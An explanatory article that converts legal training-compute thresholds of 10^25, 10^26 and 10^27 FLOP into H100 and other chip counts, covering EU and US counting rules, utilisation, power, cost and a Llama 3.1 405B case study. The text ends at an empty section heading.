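# How many AI chips it takes to reach 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP of training compute

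## From a FLOP threshold to a number of chips: the calculation

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers together, and developers do this on AI chips (also called accelerators), which companies such as Nvidia design for that kind of arithmetic. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, has a top speed of just under 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed, a single H100 would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

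Several governments have written totals of this size into law. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP in the European Union, or 10^26 in California, takes on extra legal duties. The laws count operations, but chips are what companies buy and what an inspector could find. The number of chips is the total FLOP divided by the product of the chip's speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed the developer manages to use. Developers rarely publish that share, so most chip counts for real models are estimates.

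### Why regulators count operations

Training compute is a less direct measure of a model's danger than a regulator would like, but it is known earlier, because the developer sets it while planning the run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that outsiders such as cloud providers could check the figure without seeing the model, and that compute rises with cost, so the rules apply to the developers with the most money. The study's claim that compute tracks capability rests mainly on scaling laws, the finding that language models predict text better as their training compute grows. It cites 231 language models recorded by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and chips, among which the larger runs clearly ended with lower error.

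The link between compute and capability has weak spots, which Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Better methods lower the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold catches more capable models every year. Compute predicts average scores over many tasks reasonably well but predicts scores on single tasks badly, which is a problem if the concern is one particular ability, such as help with a weapon. Tuning after the long first phase of training (pre-training) can also improve a model with very little extra compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, an open model. One tuning step, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5×10^20 FLOP, against 4×10^25 for the underlying model, and raised an aggregate score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain is small, but the step added so little compute that a threshold on total compute would miss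 it.

They still regard compute as the best proxy available before deployment, and want regulators to use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer study. The evidence supports this fairly modest use better than it supports treating total compute as a measure of danger. The US federal government has since tried measuring capability directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up classified benchmarking of models' cyber abilities to determine which models the order covers.

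### Where 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 come from

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues think legislators likely chose this threshold to cover models as good as the best ones at the time of drafting. That fits outside estimates for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts its training compute at about 2.15×10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The number is very uncertain, and their forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models.

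The number 10^26 entered American policy with President Biden's order on AI of October 2023, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It set up a duty to report training runs above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, between four and five times the estimate for GPT-4. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number stayed in use:

- California tried first with Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill joined 10^26 operations to a cost test of $100 million at cloud prices, and had a lower line of 3×10^25 for fine-tuning a model that it already covered. Governor Newsom vetoed it. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), which he signed, keeps 10^26 and drops the cost test; the heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.
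- New York's RAISE Act has the same definition since its amendment through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and they take effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) sets out.
- Illinois copied the definition nearly word for word in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with the same starting date as New York's law, though some of its duties begin only in 2028.
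- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, treats 10^26 FLOP as one of several criteria for extra safety duties. The others in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* are state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

The three American states add the compute used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training on scored answers) or other material modification to that of the original training run. A chip count for pre-training alone is therefore a lower bound on what the state laws cover. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so the threshold could change.

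Congress may yet choose a lower threshold. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal bill that sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, complaining that it would cover startups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post. The EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he puts today's leading models near 10^27, a hundred times higher. As a legal limit, 10^27 has so far appeared in proposals for treaties that would cap training runs outright.

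### Counting from the model

A developer who knows the size of the model and the amount of training text can count the operations without looking at the hardware:

**C = 6 × N × D**

Here C is the training compute. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that are active for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that the model processes in training, including repeats.

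The 6 is the number of operations per parameter it takes to train on one token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which gives 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction, takes twice as many. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that, for every layer, the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's weights and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, because the second result is used in the calculation for the layer before. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4N and the whole step 6N. Updating the weights adds very little because it happens only once per large batch of tokens.

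For scale, a model with one trillion active parameters reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

The formula can be tested on the original Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI added up the work in each layer and got 3.1×10^8 FLOP per token for a forward pass, or 6.97×10^18 FLOP for the whole training run of 7.5 billion tokens. About 150 million of the model's 213 million parameters are used in arithmetic; the rest form lookup tables that turn words into numbers. The formula therefore gives 6 × 150 million × 7.5 billion, or about 6.8×10^18 FLOP, which is about 3% below Epoch AI's count. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but Erben and colleagues found a gap of only about 6% for Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model.

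For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N must exclude the unused ones. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition after it as a single instruction. Some software counts this as one operation, but chip makers count it as two in their speed figures. Mixing the two conventions makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

### Counting from the hardware

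Outsiders rarely know N and D, which developers guard closely. They may know something about the cluster. Then the total follows from how many chips ran, for how long and how fast:

**C = n × t × P × U**

The number of chips is n, the running time in seconds is t, the peak performance of one chip in FLOP/s is P, and U is utilisation, the share of the peak that ends up as useful training work. Solved for the number of chips, this becomes:

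**n = C / (t × P × U)**

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes to its database of models, gives a worked example. OpenAI reported that one of its image models, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. Multiplying this by 86,400 seconds in a day, the chip's peak of 125×10^12 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

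According to earlier work that Erben and colleagues cite, the two formulas give close results when developers disclose enough to use both, and usually agree to within a factor of two even with some guessing. Epoch AI prefers to count from the model when it can, since the hardware route often requires a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware route to regulators. A developer reveals less by reporting chips and hours than by reporting its architecture and data, and it knows its own utilisation, so little guessing remains.

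**Peak performance and number formats.** Peak performance is the highest speed a chip can reach under ideal conditions, and it depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16 but divide them differently between range and precision, and FP8 uses 8. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed but reduces precision. A chip therefore has several peaks, and the calculation uses the one for the format in which the developer trained. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers did not report their number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units, which leaves its training compute uncertain by a factor of up to four.

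The American state definitions contain no adjustment for number format, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same FLOP total. Lower precision therefore lets a developer cross a legal threshold with fewer chips and almost no loss of capability. The extreme case is BitNet, a family of networks that replaces most multiplications with one-bit operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the model formula might shrink to 0.16 for these networks, but the figure is somewhat doubtful because they divide 6 by a ratio of energy use, not of operation counts.

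**Sparsity.** Nvidia's datasheets often print a higher speed marked with an asterisk. This figure assumes that two out of every four neighbouring weights are zero, so the chip can skip them. Epoch AI advises ignoring it for training. In BF16, the H100 reaches 989 TFLOP/s (1 TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s) without sparsity and 1,979 with it, so using the higher figure halves the estimated number of chips. The mistake is easy to make because 1,979 TFLOP/s is also the H100's speed in FP8 without sparsity.

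**Utilisation.** No training run gets near its chips' peak speed. Processors often wait for data from memory, which has not sped up as much as arithmetic has. Chips also wait for results from other chips, so the slowest one holds up the rest. The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the number of operations the model's formula requires divided by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time.

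Breakdowns reduce utilisation further on large clusters. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each optical link fails once in five years, a new cluster of 100,000 H100s will have its first failure after about 26 minutes. Restarting from the last saved copy of the model can lose 99 two-second steps on every chip, or 229 chip-days of work in total. Copying the state from neighbouring chips cuts the loss to about four chip-days, and they report that most leading laboratories have switched to this method. The utilisation in the formula should be an average over the whole run, including stoppages. A cluster that reaches 40% while running but is stopped for a tenth of the time has a utilisation of 36%.

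### 10^26 FLOP on H100s

Take a run that must reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days on H100s, in BF16, at 35% utilisation.

1. Each chip achieves 989×10^12 × 0.35 = 3.46×10^14 FLOP/s.
2. One hundred days are 100 × 86,400 = 8.64×10^6 seconds.
3. In that time one chip performs 3.46×10^14 × 8.64×10^6 = 2.99×10^21 FLOP.
4. Dividing, 10^26 / 2.99×10^21 gives about 33,400 chips.

Together these chips work for about 80 million chip-hours, or 8 million for every 10^25 FLOP. Patel and Nishball estimate that 100,000 H100s running for 100 days in FP8, also at 35% of peak, would deliver about 6×10^26 FLOP. In BF16 the peak is half as high, so the same cluster would deliver about 3×10^26. A third of it would therefore deliver about 10^26, which is consistent with our figure of 33,400 chips.

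The 100-day run is a convention, but it falls within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues, drawing on Epoch AI's data, give as the usual length of a modern training run. Epoch AI found that, among the largest models, training time has grown about 1.5 times a year since 2018, while the number of chips has grown 1.7 times a year and hardware speed 1.4 times. Training time cannot keep growing at this rate for long, and Erben and colleagues think a run of more than a year is unlikely.

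Epoch AI's notes give 30 to 50% as the typical utilisation of large distributed runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60%. Epoch AI's older guide collects reports from 10%, for a team that puts in little effort, up to 62% for one of Google's systems. Patel and Nishball wrote in mid-2024 that laboratories training trillion-parameter models on H100s were getting up to 40% in FP16 and 35% in FP8, which makes FP8 1.75 times as fast in practice, rather than twice as fast as on the datasheet. So 35% is fairly cautious for a skilled team. It may be a little low by now, since Epoch AI finds that utilisation is rising by a factor of about 1.1 a year, though from only 22 models.

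How much do these choices matter? The table gives the number of H100s for 10^26 FLOP in BF16.

| Utilisation | 60 days | 100 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65,000 | 39,000 | 32,500 |
| 35% | 55,700 | 33,400 | 27,900 |
| 40% | 48,800 | 29,300 | 24,400 |
| 50% | 39,000 | 23,400 | 19,500 |

The number of chips needed differs by a factor of 3.3 between the extreme combinations of assumptions. A developer willing to train for a year could use even fewer, since about 9,200 H100s at 35% utilisation would reach 10^26 FLOP in that time. A threshold on total operations therefore does not by itself set a minimum cluster size.

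### The same sum for other chips

The choice of chip affects the result much more than the schedule does. The next table keeps the 100-day run and 35% utilization and changes only the chip's peak performance, always for 16-bit numbers without sparsity.

| Chip | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Achieved at 35% (TFLOP/s) | Chip-hours per 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^25 | Chips for 10^26 | Chips for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
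| V100 | 125 | 44 | 63.5 million | 26,500 | 265,000 | 2.65 million |
| A100 | 312 | 109 | 25.4 million | 10,600 | 106,000 | 1.06 million |
| H100 | 989 | 346 | 8.0 million | 3,340 | 33,400 | 334,000 |
| B200 | 2,250–2,500 | 788–875 | 3.2–3.5 million | 1,320–1,470 | 13,200–14,700 | 132,000–147,000 |

All four are Nvidia data-centre chips, listed from oldest to newest. The A100's 312 TFLOP/s closely matches the 314 TFLOP/s per chip implied by Patel and Nishball's peak of 6.28×10^18 FLOP/s for a cluster of 20,000 A100s. The B200, from the Blackwell generation, has a range because Nvidia sells the design at different power limits, which affect its speed.

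Assuming 35% utilization for every chip understates how many older chips are needed. V100s have less memory and slower links than H100s, so a developer would have to spread a big model over many more of them and would lose more time to communication. The V100 row is therefore best read as a minimum. The table could overstate the counts for the newest chips, since developers increasingly train in FP8. If FP8 training also reached 35% utilization, the H100 count for 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 16,700.

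### From chips to megawatts

Chips need electricity, and a large site has to arrange for it long before training begins. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes for its data on GPU clusters multiply four numbers:

**site power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × PUE**

The power per chip is the manufacturer's rated maximum, 700 watts for an H100. Server overhead accounts for the other equipment in the server. Epoch AI sets it at 1.82, because Nvidia's server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, of which the chips account for 5.6. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the power drawn by the whole building divided by the power drawn by its computers; most of the difference goes to cooling. Specialised AI data centres in the United States averaged 1.14 in 2023. Multiplying these three figures by 100,000 H100s gives about 145 MW.

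Patel and Nishball start with the chip's 700 watts, add about 575 for the processors, network cards and power supplies in the same server, and then add roughly 10% for storage and switches elsewhere in the cluster. This comes to about 1,400 watts a chip, or 140 MW for 100,000 chips, and they give the total as about 150 MW. That total excludes cooling. Their estimate of yearly consumption, 1.59 terawatt-hours, equals an average of about 180 MW, which presumably includes cooling.

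At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, the 33,400 chips of the worked example draw about 50 MW, more than the 30 MW that Patel and Nishball give for El Capitan, the largest supercomputer at a US national laboratory. The same run on older chips takes more chips and more power. Epoch AI's formula gives about 88 MW for A100s, which are rated at a maximum of 400 watts each, and 165 MW for V100s, which are rated at 300 watts. These two figures are rough because the formula's overhead factor comes from an H100 server. A run of 10^27 FLOP on H100s needs around 500 MW, which a company could hardly hide from the local grid operator. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 5 MW, which many ordinary data centres draw.

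## The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and the Commission's counting rules

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the official method for converting chips into FLOP for the EU's threshold. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

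Neither the threshold nor the counting rules appear to have changed since July 2025. The European Commission acknowledges, in its answers to common questions about the guidelines, that it must adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, but it mainly postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a law firm's summary, mentions no change to the compute threshold. An independent website's guide to the regulation, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, concludes that it rolled back nothing already in force. Mondaq dates the guidelines 18 July 2026, but this is probably an error, because the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025.

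### What goes into the count

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission wants developers to add up all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Pre-training and fine-tuning both count, as does generating synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model) unless that data is publicly accessible. Discarded samples also count, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100.

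Synthetic data can add a lot of compute. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 operations per active parameter, compared with 6 for training on it. But a developer that keeps one sample in ten generates ten tokens for each one it trains on, so generation takes 20 operations per parameter and training takes 6. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and then trains on the best trillion. Generation takes 2×10^24 FLOP and training takes 6×10^23, which together are about a quarter of the threshold. The answers a model writes during reinforcement learning presumably count in the same way, and they could make up a large part of the total for models that rely heavily on this method.

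Developers may leave out several other kinds of work:

- tests that do not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour);
- exploratory research and failed experiments, from which only the researchers learn something;
- the training of a parent model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
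- the recomputation of activations, which are intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. Developers often delete them to save memory and then calculate them a second time.

The counting rules leave some cases unclear. For example, the Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model but does not mention the compute used to run it on every answer. Running the reward model arguably contributes to the capabilities of the model being trained, in which case that compute would count.

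Erben and colleagues propose some different rules. They would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, because developers can reuse the data for other models and an auditor can hardly tell which model produced it. They concede that this is in tension with recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. They would include the compute used to run an auxiliary model when its output depends on the particular model being trained.

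The gap is widest for combined models. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, for a total of 10^25. The Commission wants developers to include the compute behind any existing weights they build into a model, which, read literally, gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues admit that their rule could let a developer hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, though they see no sign that anyone does this. The Commission's rule is harder to evade, but it probably overstates what such a combination can do.

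### From chips to FLOP

Developers may use any method to estimate the total, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. The Commission describes two, the count from the model and the count from the hardware. It writes the hardware formula as:

**C = N × L × H × U**

N is the number of chips here, L the running time in seconds, H the peak performance and U the utilisation.

If a cluster contains several kinds of chip, H is their average peak performance, weighted by the number of each kind. For example, 1,000 H100s and 3,000 A100s have an average peak of about 481 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats. At 50% utilisation they would perform 8.3×10^24 FLOP in 100 days, somewhat below the threshold. If the cluster grows during the run, the developer calculates the FLOP for each period separately and adds the results.

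All operations count equally, whatever their precision. A developer that trains in FP8, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its V3 model, therefore needs about half as many chip-hours to reach the threshold as it would in BF16 at the same utilisation. The same is true under the American state laws.

U is the weakest part of the formula because the Commission defines it only as "GPU utilisation". Monitoring software uses the same name for the share of time a chip is doing any work, which can stay near 100% while the chip achieves a third of its peak performance. A developer that entered 95% where the right figure was 35% would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.7. The Commission most likely means model FLOP utilisation, which Erben and colleagues use in the same formula. The Commission's exclusion of recomputed activations also supports this reading, since recomputation keeps a chip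 busy without adding to the operations that the model formula counts.

Chip-hours can also include work that does not count toward the threshold. Erben and colleagues note that the hardware-based method cannot show what particular operations were used for, so a developer that ran evaluations or failed experiments on the same cluster has to separate those hours in its own records.

### The annex's hardware examples

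The European Commission applies the hardware formula to two small, unnamed models. Model B is an image generator with one billion parameters, and its developer reported 200,000 hours on A100s, or 7.2×10^8 chip-seconds. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 TFLOP/s and 50% utilisation, which gives 1.08×10^23 FLOP, and rounds this to 10^23. With the A100's exact peak of 312 TFLOP/s, the result is 1.12×10^23 FLOP.

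The Commission also uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which it generally treats a model as general-purpose, and so subject to the Act's basic duties, if the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. Model B is above this threshold at 50% utilisation, but at 35% utilisation, and with the exact peak, its total would be only 7.9×10^22 FLOP.

Model H is a language model with one billion parameters and 370,000 reported hours on H100s. With a peak of 989 TFLOP/s and the same 50%, the calculation is 370,000 × 3,600 × 989×10^12 × 0.5, or 6.59×10^23 FLOP. (The annex has 6.5×10^23, a small rounding error.)

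This figure looks too high when checked against a count based on the model's parameters and tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, a model with one billion parameters would have to process about 110 trillion tokens to use 6.59×10^23 FLOP. The annex's token counts for six other small language models range from 3.3 to 36 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, Model H would have needed only about 2.2×10^23 FLOP, and its chips would have run at 16% of their peak. The developer may have used far more text than the others, or the 370,000 hours may include work besides the model's own training steps. But if the chips ran slower than the Commission assumed, its estimate is at least three times too high, a much larger error than the 30% it allows developers.

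### 10^25 FLOP in H100s

The annex's examples are all far below 10^25 FLOP, but the same assumptions apply at that scale. At 50% utilisation, an H100 performs 4.95×10^14 FLOP/s in BF16, or 1.78×10^18 FLOP an hour. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 5.6 million H100-hours, roughly 15 times the hours reported for Model H. At 35% utilisation, it would take about 8.0 million.

The table converts these hours into cluster sizes. It also includes the totals 30% below and above the threshold, because the Commission accepts an estimate of 10^25 if the true figure is within that range.

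| Utilisation | True total (FLOP) | H100-hours | H100s for 30 days | H100s for 100 days | H100s for 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7×10^24 | 3.9 million | 5,460 | 1,640 | 910 |
| 50% | 10^25 | 5.6 million | 7,800 | 2,340 | 1,300 |
| 50% | 1.3×10^25 | 7.3 million | 10,140 | 3,040 | 1,690 |
| 35% | 7×10^24 | 5.6 million | 7,800 | 2,340 | 1,300 |
| 35% | 10^25 | 8.0 million | 11,150 | 3,340 | 1,860 |
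| 35% | 1.3×10^25 | 10.4 million | 14,490 | 4,350 | 2,420 |

A cluster of 2,340 H100s running for 100 days performs 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation and 7×10^24 at 35%. If a developer assumes 50% and achieves 35%, the true total is 30% below its estimate, which is the most the margin allows. If it assumes 35% and achieves 50%, the true total is 43% above its estimate and outside the margin. Utilisation varies so much between runs that a developer can't reliably stay within the margin by assuming a typical value, so it has to measure its own. Outsiders who know only the number of chips and the dates will often be wrong by more than 30%.

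These are small clusters by current standards. A site with 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation would pass 10^25 FLOP in 56 hours.

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model took exactly 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 1.9 million H100-hours at 50% utilisation, or 780 H100s running for 100 days.

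### When a developer has to report

The 30% margin does not change the threshold. The European Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant digits and describing its method. An estimate of 9×10^24 does not require notification, even though the margin allows a true total of up to 1.17×10^25.

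A developer below the threshold must keep tracking its compute for as long as the model is in use, because the Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model. A developer whose model starts at 9×10^24 FLOP could reach the threshold through updates alone, since the remaining 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation, or 100 days on about 230 chips.

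Developers above the threshold can argue that their model is not among the most advanced. They bear the burden of proof, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission will consider how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a developer at 1.2×10^25 has a better case than one at 10^26.

### What 10^25 FLOP costs

In early 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* what a developer would pay for this much compute. He assumed that the developer trains on H100s in FP8, achieves 40% of each chip's peak performance (which he rounds to 2,000 TFLOP/s) and pays $2 per chip-hour.

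1. Each chip achieves 800 TFLOP/s, or 2.88×10^18 FLOP an hour.
2. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes 3.47 million chip-hours, which cost $6.9 million.
3. Reaching 10^26 takes ten times as many, for $69 million.
4. Clark then multiplies both costs by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster problems and other mishaps, and arrives at $10.4 million and $104 million.

After the last step, the developer pays for 5.2 million chip-hours per 10^25 FLOP. This implies 533 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 27% of the FP8 peak or 54% of the BF16 peak. Clark's final figure is therefore close to the result under the Commission's assumption of 50% utilisation in BF16. The table compares the two with runs at 35% utilisation.

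| Assumptions for H100s | Achieved per chip (TFLOP/s) | Chip-hours per 10^25 FLOP | Cost at $2 an hour | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, 40% (Clark, before mishaps) | 800 | 3.5 million | $6.9 million | 1,450 |
| FP8, 35% | 693 | 4.0 million | $8.0 million | 1,670 |
| FP8, 27% (Clark, with mishaps) | 533 | 5.2 million | $10.4 million | 2,170 |
| BF16, 50% (Commission) | 495 | 5.6 million | $11.2 million | 2,340 |
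| BF16, 35% | 346 | 8.0 million | $16.1 million | 3,340 |

Clark's allowance for mishaps adds more to the bill than to the FLOP count under the EU rules, because the Commission lets developers leave out failed experiments. A regulator who estimated the count from a cloud invoice would therefore overestimate it.

The European Commission estimates that a model at the threshold costs tens of millions, which is higher than most of these figures. Different assumptions about speed could explain the gap, since applying Clark's factor of 1.5 to the slowest case in the table gives $24 million. The Commission may also have included costs other than chip time. Clark's own figure for 10^26 FLOP is close to the $100 million cost test in California's vetoed bill. He also priced 10^26 FLOP on A100s at $119 million, assuming 60% utilisation and $0.80 an hour, before any allowance for mishaps. The 60% rests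 on what he calls "anecdata" and is near the top of the range that Erben and colleagues give.

Clark predicted from these costs that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. Few developers had spent $100 million on a single run at the time, but many had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that Mistral, a French company, was one of them. The Commission has said that a handful of companies develop such models, though it allows that this may change. The chip counts favour Clark's view. Few companies could rent the 33,400 H100s that a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes at 35% utilisation, but a well-funded startup could rent the 3,340 needed for 10^25 FLOP.

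## Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8×10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s

Meta released the language model Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published how many H100s it had used for training, for how long, and how fast they ran. The run used 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which is between the EU's threshold and the American ones. Meta has since tested training on six times as many H100s, but this remains the best-documented H100 run above 10^25 FLOP, so it is a good check on the 35% utilisation assumed in the worked examples.

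### Two counts of one run

Meta's own account, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has everything needed to count from the model. The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405×10^9 × 15.6×10^12 = 3.79×10^25 FLOP

Meta rounds this to 3.8×10^25.

For the count from the hardware, the model card from Meta gives 30.84 million H100-hours, or 1.11×10^11 chip-seconds. Dividing 3.8×10^25 FLOP by that gives 342 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 35% of the H100's BF16 peak of 989. (The Commission's assumed 50% would have turned the same hours into 5.5×10^25 FLOP, about 45% too much.)

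Meta trained two smaller models on about the same amount of text, but at lower utilization. The 70-billion-parameter model took 7.0 million H100-hours and the 8-billion one took 1.46 million, or about 25% and 14% of peak. The hours may include work other than the final training runs, or Meta may have tuned its largest run most carefully. Applying the largest model's 35% to the smallest model's hours would overestimate its training compute by a factor of 2.5.

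### Why 35% and not 41%

Meta reports 38 to 43% model FLOPs utilization for the 405B model, depending on the stage of training. The table lists these figures beside the averages for the whole run.

| H100 throughput | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 chips, while running | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 chips, while running | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 chips, very long texts, while running | 380 | 38% |
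| Whole run, with NVIDIA's operation count | 372 | 38% |
| Whole run, with 6 operations per parameter and token | 342 | 35% |

Part of the gap is lost time. Meta's percentages describe chips that are running training steps, while the hours on the model card presumably include time when a failure had stopped the job. Meta reports that the share of time spent on useful training was "higher than 90%". At 90%, 400 TFLOP/s falls to 360 TFLOP/s, which leaves about 5% unexplained.

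The rest may come from how Meta counted operations, since the factor of 6 leaves out some of the work. In its benchmarking notes for the same model, NVIDIA puts one passage of 8,192 tokens at 2.17×10^16 FLOP, which is about 6.5 operations per parameter and token, or 9% more than the formula. Erben and colleagues had found a gap of 6%. With NVIDIA's count, the run took 4.1×10^25 FLOP and the chips averaged 372 TFLOP/s over all their hours, or 93% of the 400 they reached while running. That fits Meta's statement about useful time well, but it assumes that Meta measured throughput the way NVIDIA does, which is a guess.

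The difference between the two totals, 3.8×10^25 and 4.1×10^25 FLOP, is well within the 30% error that the EU allows. But the choice of count could determine whether a model near a legal threshold exceeds it.

### Where the speed goes

Even when everything works, the chips run at only 41% of their peak speed. Most of the losses start with memory. Training stores three four-byte numbers for every parameter: the parameter itself and two running averages that guide its updates. For Llama 3.1 405B this adds up to 4,860 gigabytes, the entire memory of 61 H100s, before counting any intermediate results. Meta therefore spread each copy of the model over 128 chips and trained 128 copies side by side.

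Meta divided the work within each copy of the model in two ways. The eight chips in a server share the arithmetic of each layer, constantly exchanging data over the fast links inside the server. Sixteen servers each hold a different block of layers, and each passes its results to the next.

The assembly line wastes time at both ends of every step. The last server has nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the first one runs out of work before the last has finished. Meta gives the idle share as:

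**(PP − 1) / (V × M)**

PP is the number of groups of chips in the line, V is the number of blocks of layers each group holds, and M is the number of small batches sent down the line in one step. In Meta's example, four groups hold two blocks each and process ten batches, so the idle share is (4 − 1)/(2 × 10), or 15%. Uneven work adds to the idle time, because the line moves only as fast as its slowest group. The first and last groups have extra tasks, so Meta gave each of them one layer fewer. This matches the model's 126 layers, two fewer than sixteen groups of eight would hold.

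After each step, all 128 copies must also exchange gradients, the corrections each has computed for the weights, so that they all make the same update. Much of this exchange can overlap with other work. Chips can start sending the gradients for one layer while they are still computing those for the layer before it, as soumith.ch's *How to train a model on 10k H100 GPUs?* (2024) explains. Meta's cluster had full bandwidth within each group of 3,072 chips but only a seventh of that between groups, so Meta kept the most demanding traffic inside servers and let only the exchanges that tolerate delay cross the slow links.

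Meta's utilisation fell from 43% on 8,192 chips to 41% on 16,384. Both clusters processed about 16 million tokens per step, so each copy of the model handled 16 passages of text on the larger one instead of 32. Meta attributes the drop to this smaller share of the batch. If another doubling lowered utilisation by the same amount, it would be about 39%.

Meta avoided recomputing activations for 8,192-token sequences by freeing memory as soon as it could. In the final stage of pre-training, which used 131,072-token sequences, it also had to split each sequence across 16 chips, and utilisation fell to 38%.

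Slow components also slow training, and they are harder to notice than broken ones. Meta found that hot afternoons reduced throughput by 1 to 2%. According to *MCCL* (2026), slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that competing background tasks and network faults slow training by about 35% on average while they last.

### 54 days of interruptions

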